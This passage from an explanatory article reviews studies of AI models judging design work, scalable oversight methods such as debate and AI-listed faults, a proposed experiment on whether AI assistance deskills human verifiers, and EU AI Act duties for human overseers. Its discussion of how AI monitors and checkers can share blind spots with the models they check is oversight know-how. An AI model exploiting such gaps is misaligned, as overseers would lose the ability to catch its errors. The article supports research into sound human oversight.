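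The nine judges were freely downloadable models and specialised scoring programs, not the strongest models available. Huang and colleagues used newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) to score the Figma designs, and compared the scores with professional designers' choices. The results depended heavily on the instructions.

| What the judges had to score | Agreement with designers |
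|---|---|
| Overall quality | 65.6% |
| Six broad aspects, such as layout | 71.2% |
| 22 detailed criteria | 76.6% |

Current models may well be better judges than the ones in TASTE, but the two results are not directly comparable. The agents in the Figma study differed widely in ability, so many of the choices must have been easy. Designers preferred the best agent's work in 78% of its comparisons and the worst agent's in 14%. Two of the models used as judges had also made some of the designs.

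The 11-point improvement came from criteria based partly on faults that professional designers had found in the agents' work. The criteria put some of the designers' skill into a form a model could use. As models improve and make different mistakes, people with that skill will have to update the criteria.

AI can also learn to correct faults that people have described. Huang and colleagues planted 20 types of error in Figma pages and had Claude Opus 5 find and fix them without telling it what they were. They then trained a much smaller model on records of these repairs. In 100 comparisons on new tasks, designers preferred the trained model's designs 90 times and the original model's twice.

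### High scores on easy or unchecked tests

Some tests make automated judges look better than they are. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that five models agreed with three experts on every pair of book, brand and technology designs, and on 84% to 91% of the visual ones. But the experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the pairs were too easy. They also concluded that a perfect score in a field meant the test had not measured taste in that field.

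Automated judges do better on questions with definite answers. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), one judge decided whether two pictures showed the same subject. It agreed with two professional designers nearly as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.89 against 0.93). The comparison slightly favors the judge because it leaves out the pairs on which the designers disagreed. A studio could still use such a judge to check that a character looks the same on every page of a picture book.

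Supervisors also have to explain what is wrong, and automated judges disagree about which explanations are useful. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) showed AI judges a photograph with two critiques, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which would help the photographer more. Claude Opus 5 agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 85.8% of pairs but with the older GPT-4o on only 52.4%. Limiting critiques to 60 words made every judge choose the model's critique less often, by 6 to 19 percentage points. For all but the strongest models, whether a company concludes that AI critics are better or worse than people could therefore depend on which judge it chooses.

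*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when no designer checks the result, an AI judge can score generated posters above award-winning ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100 award-winning posters and the posters that six image generators made for the same briefs. Posters from one generator, ArtArk, averaged 79.6 out of 100, while the award winners averaged 78.3. ArtArk's posters scored 12.8 points higher for visual organisation but 5.8 points lower for originality.

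Originality made up 30% of the total score. If it had made up more than about 43%, the award winners would have come out ahead. Designers argue about how much originality should matter in a poster, and an automated judge can only apply the weighting it is given. The benchmark's code is hosted under an account called ArtArk-AI, so its creators may have an interest in the result.

All the tests that check automated judges rely on skilled people to supply the right answers. A studio that replaced its designers with an automated judge would lose its best means of finding out when the judge was wrong.

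### Using AI to help people check AI

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI on work that people can't easily judge by themselves. Most give the supervisor AI help that turns one hard judgement into several easier ones. For example, one model might list possible faults in another model's program for a person to check. Two models might argue for opposite conclusions while a person decides which argument is sounder. If people can judge these smaller questions reliably, they may be able to supervise systems that are more capable than they are.

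There is some evidence from translation that a short list of what to check helps raters notice faults. But a human translator wrote that list, and a model writing its own may leave off the same faults it misses in its work.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a study in which imperfect fact-checking advice from an AI made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. A supervisor therefore has to judge when to overrule the AI without relying on its help.

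It is also unclear what AI help does to the supervisor's own ability over time. In August 2026 Trattner proposed an experiment to find out, and revised the proposal in September. It concerns people who check whether online claims are true, but researchers could use the same design for people who check code or pictures. It randomly assigns people to practise in one of four ways:

- The AI gives its verdict before they make their own judgement.
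- The AI shows them evidence and asks for their judgement before it reveals its verdict.
- They check claims without AI.
- They do something unrelated for the same amount of time.

One or two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI. The experiment produces two measures:

transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after AI practice − later unaided accuracy after other practice

tool-removal cost = accuracy with the AI − accuracy without it, soon after practice

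In Trattner's invented example, having the AI available raises accuracy by 20 points. Later accuracy without the AI is 70% for people who practised with it, 70% for those who practised alone and 60% for those who did not practise. The transfer effect is therefore zero compared with practising alone, so the AI's extra help lasts only while it is available. Trattner calls this "verification on loan". But the transfer effect is +10 points compared with not practising, so people did learn something from working with the AI.

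A company that wants to know whether AI help is better than no training should compare its reviewers with people who did not practise. If it is deciding whether AI help should replace unaided practice, it should compare them with people who practised alone. Most studies of deskilling make only one of these comparisons. A small difference that could be due to chance would not settle either question. As Trattner points out, researchers have to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then test enough people to rule out a loss of that size.

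The experiment should also include wrong advice from the AI. If the AI is always right during practice, people who copy it will do well, and the results won't show whether anyone can catch its mistakes. To test supervision, researchers could have the AI miss some planted faults and report faults that don't exist.

Unaided skill matters even when an AI helper is always available, because the helper and the model it checks may well overlook the same fault if they were trained on similar data. The supervisor's own skill is then the only remaining check. Accountants who use a calculator instead of doing long division by hand don't face this problem, because a calculator doesn't make mistakes that match those in the accounts.

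AI researchers seem to have paid little attention to this risk. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none about deskilling. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers from 2025 dealt with any threat to users' thinking or mental health. A keyword search misses papers that use other terms. Much of the research on deskilling also appears in medicine, education and economics, and the researchers who build oversight methods may not be reading it.

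### What EU law requires of human overseers

European law relies on competent human overseers. The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who can get a loan. Article 14 covers the design of these systems. Their providers must make it possible for overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
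- interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily;
- ignore or reverse its output, or stop the system.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A deployer would therefore break the law if it gave a stop button to someone who couldn't tell when to press it, even if the provider had designed the button well.

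Neither set of duties applies yet. Both were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. An amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and education, and left the oversight duties unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The new date also applies to deployers (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

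In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticises the Act for requiring too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the delay solved little and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Deskilling raises a different concern, that the Act may require too little of the people who oversee those systems.

Ordinary illustration is not on the high-risk list, so a European studio would have no duty under Article 26 to keep its artists competent. But a company that adapted a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could take on a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

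Neither article sets a test of competence or a minimum amount of practice. Suppose a company appoints a recruiter as overseer in December 2027, after she has spent fifteen years reading applications herself. By 2037 she may have spent ten years approving the software's shortlists. Her qualifications will look the same on paper, but the company will not know whether she can still spot a good candidate the software has rejected. It could find out by mixing in some applications the software is known to have ranked wrongly and counting how many she catches.
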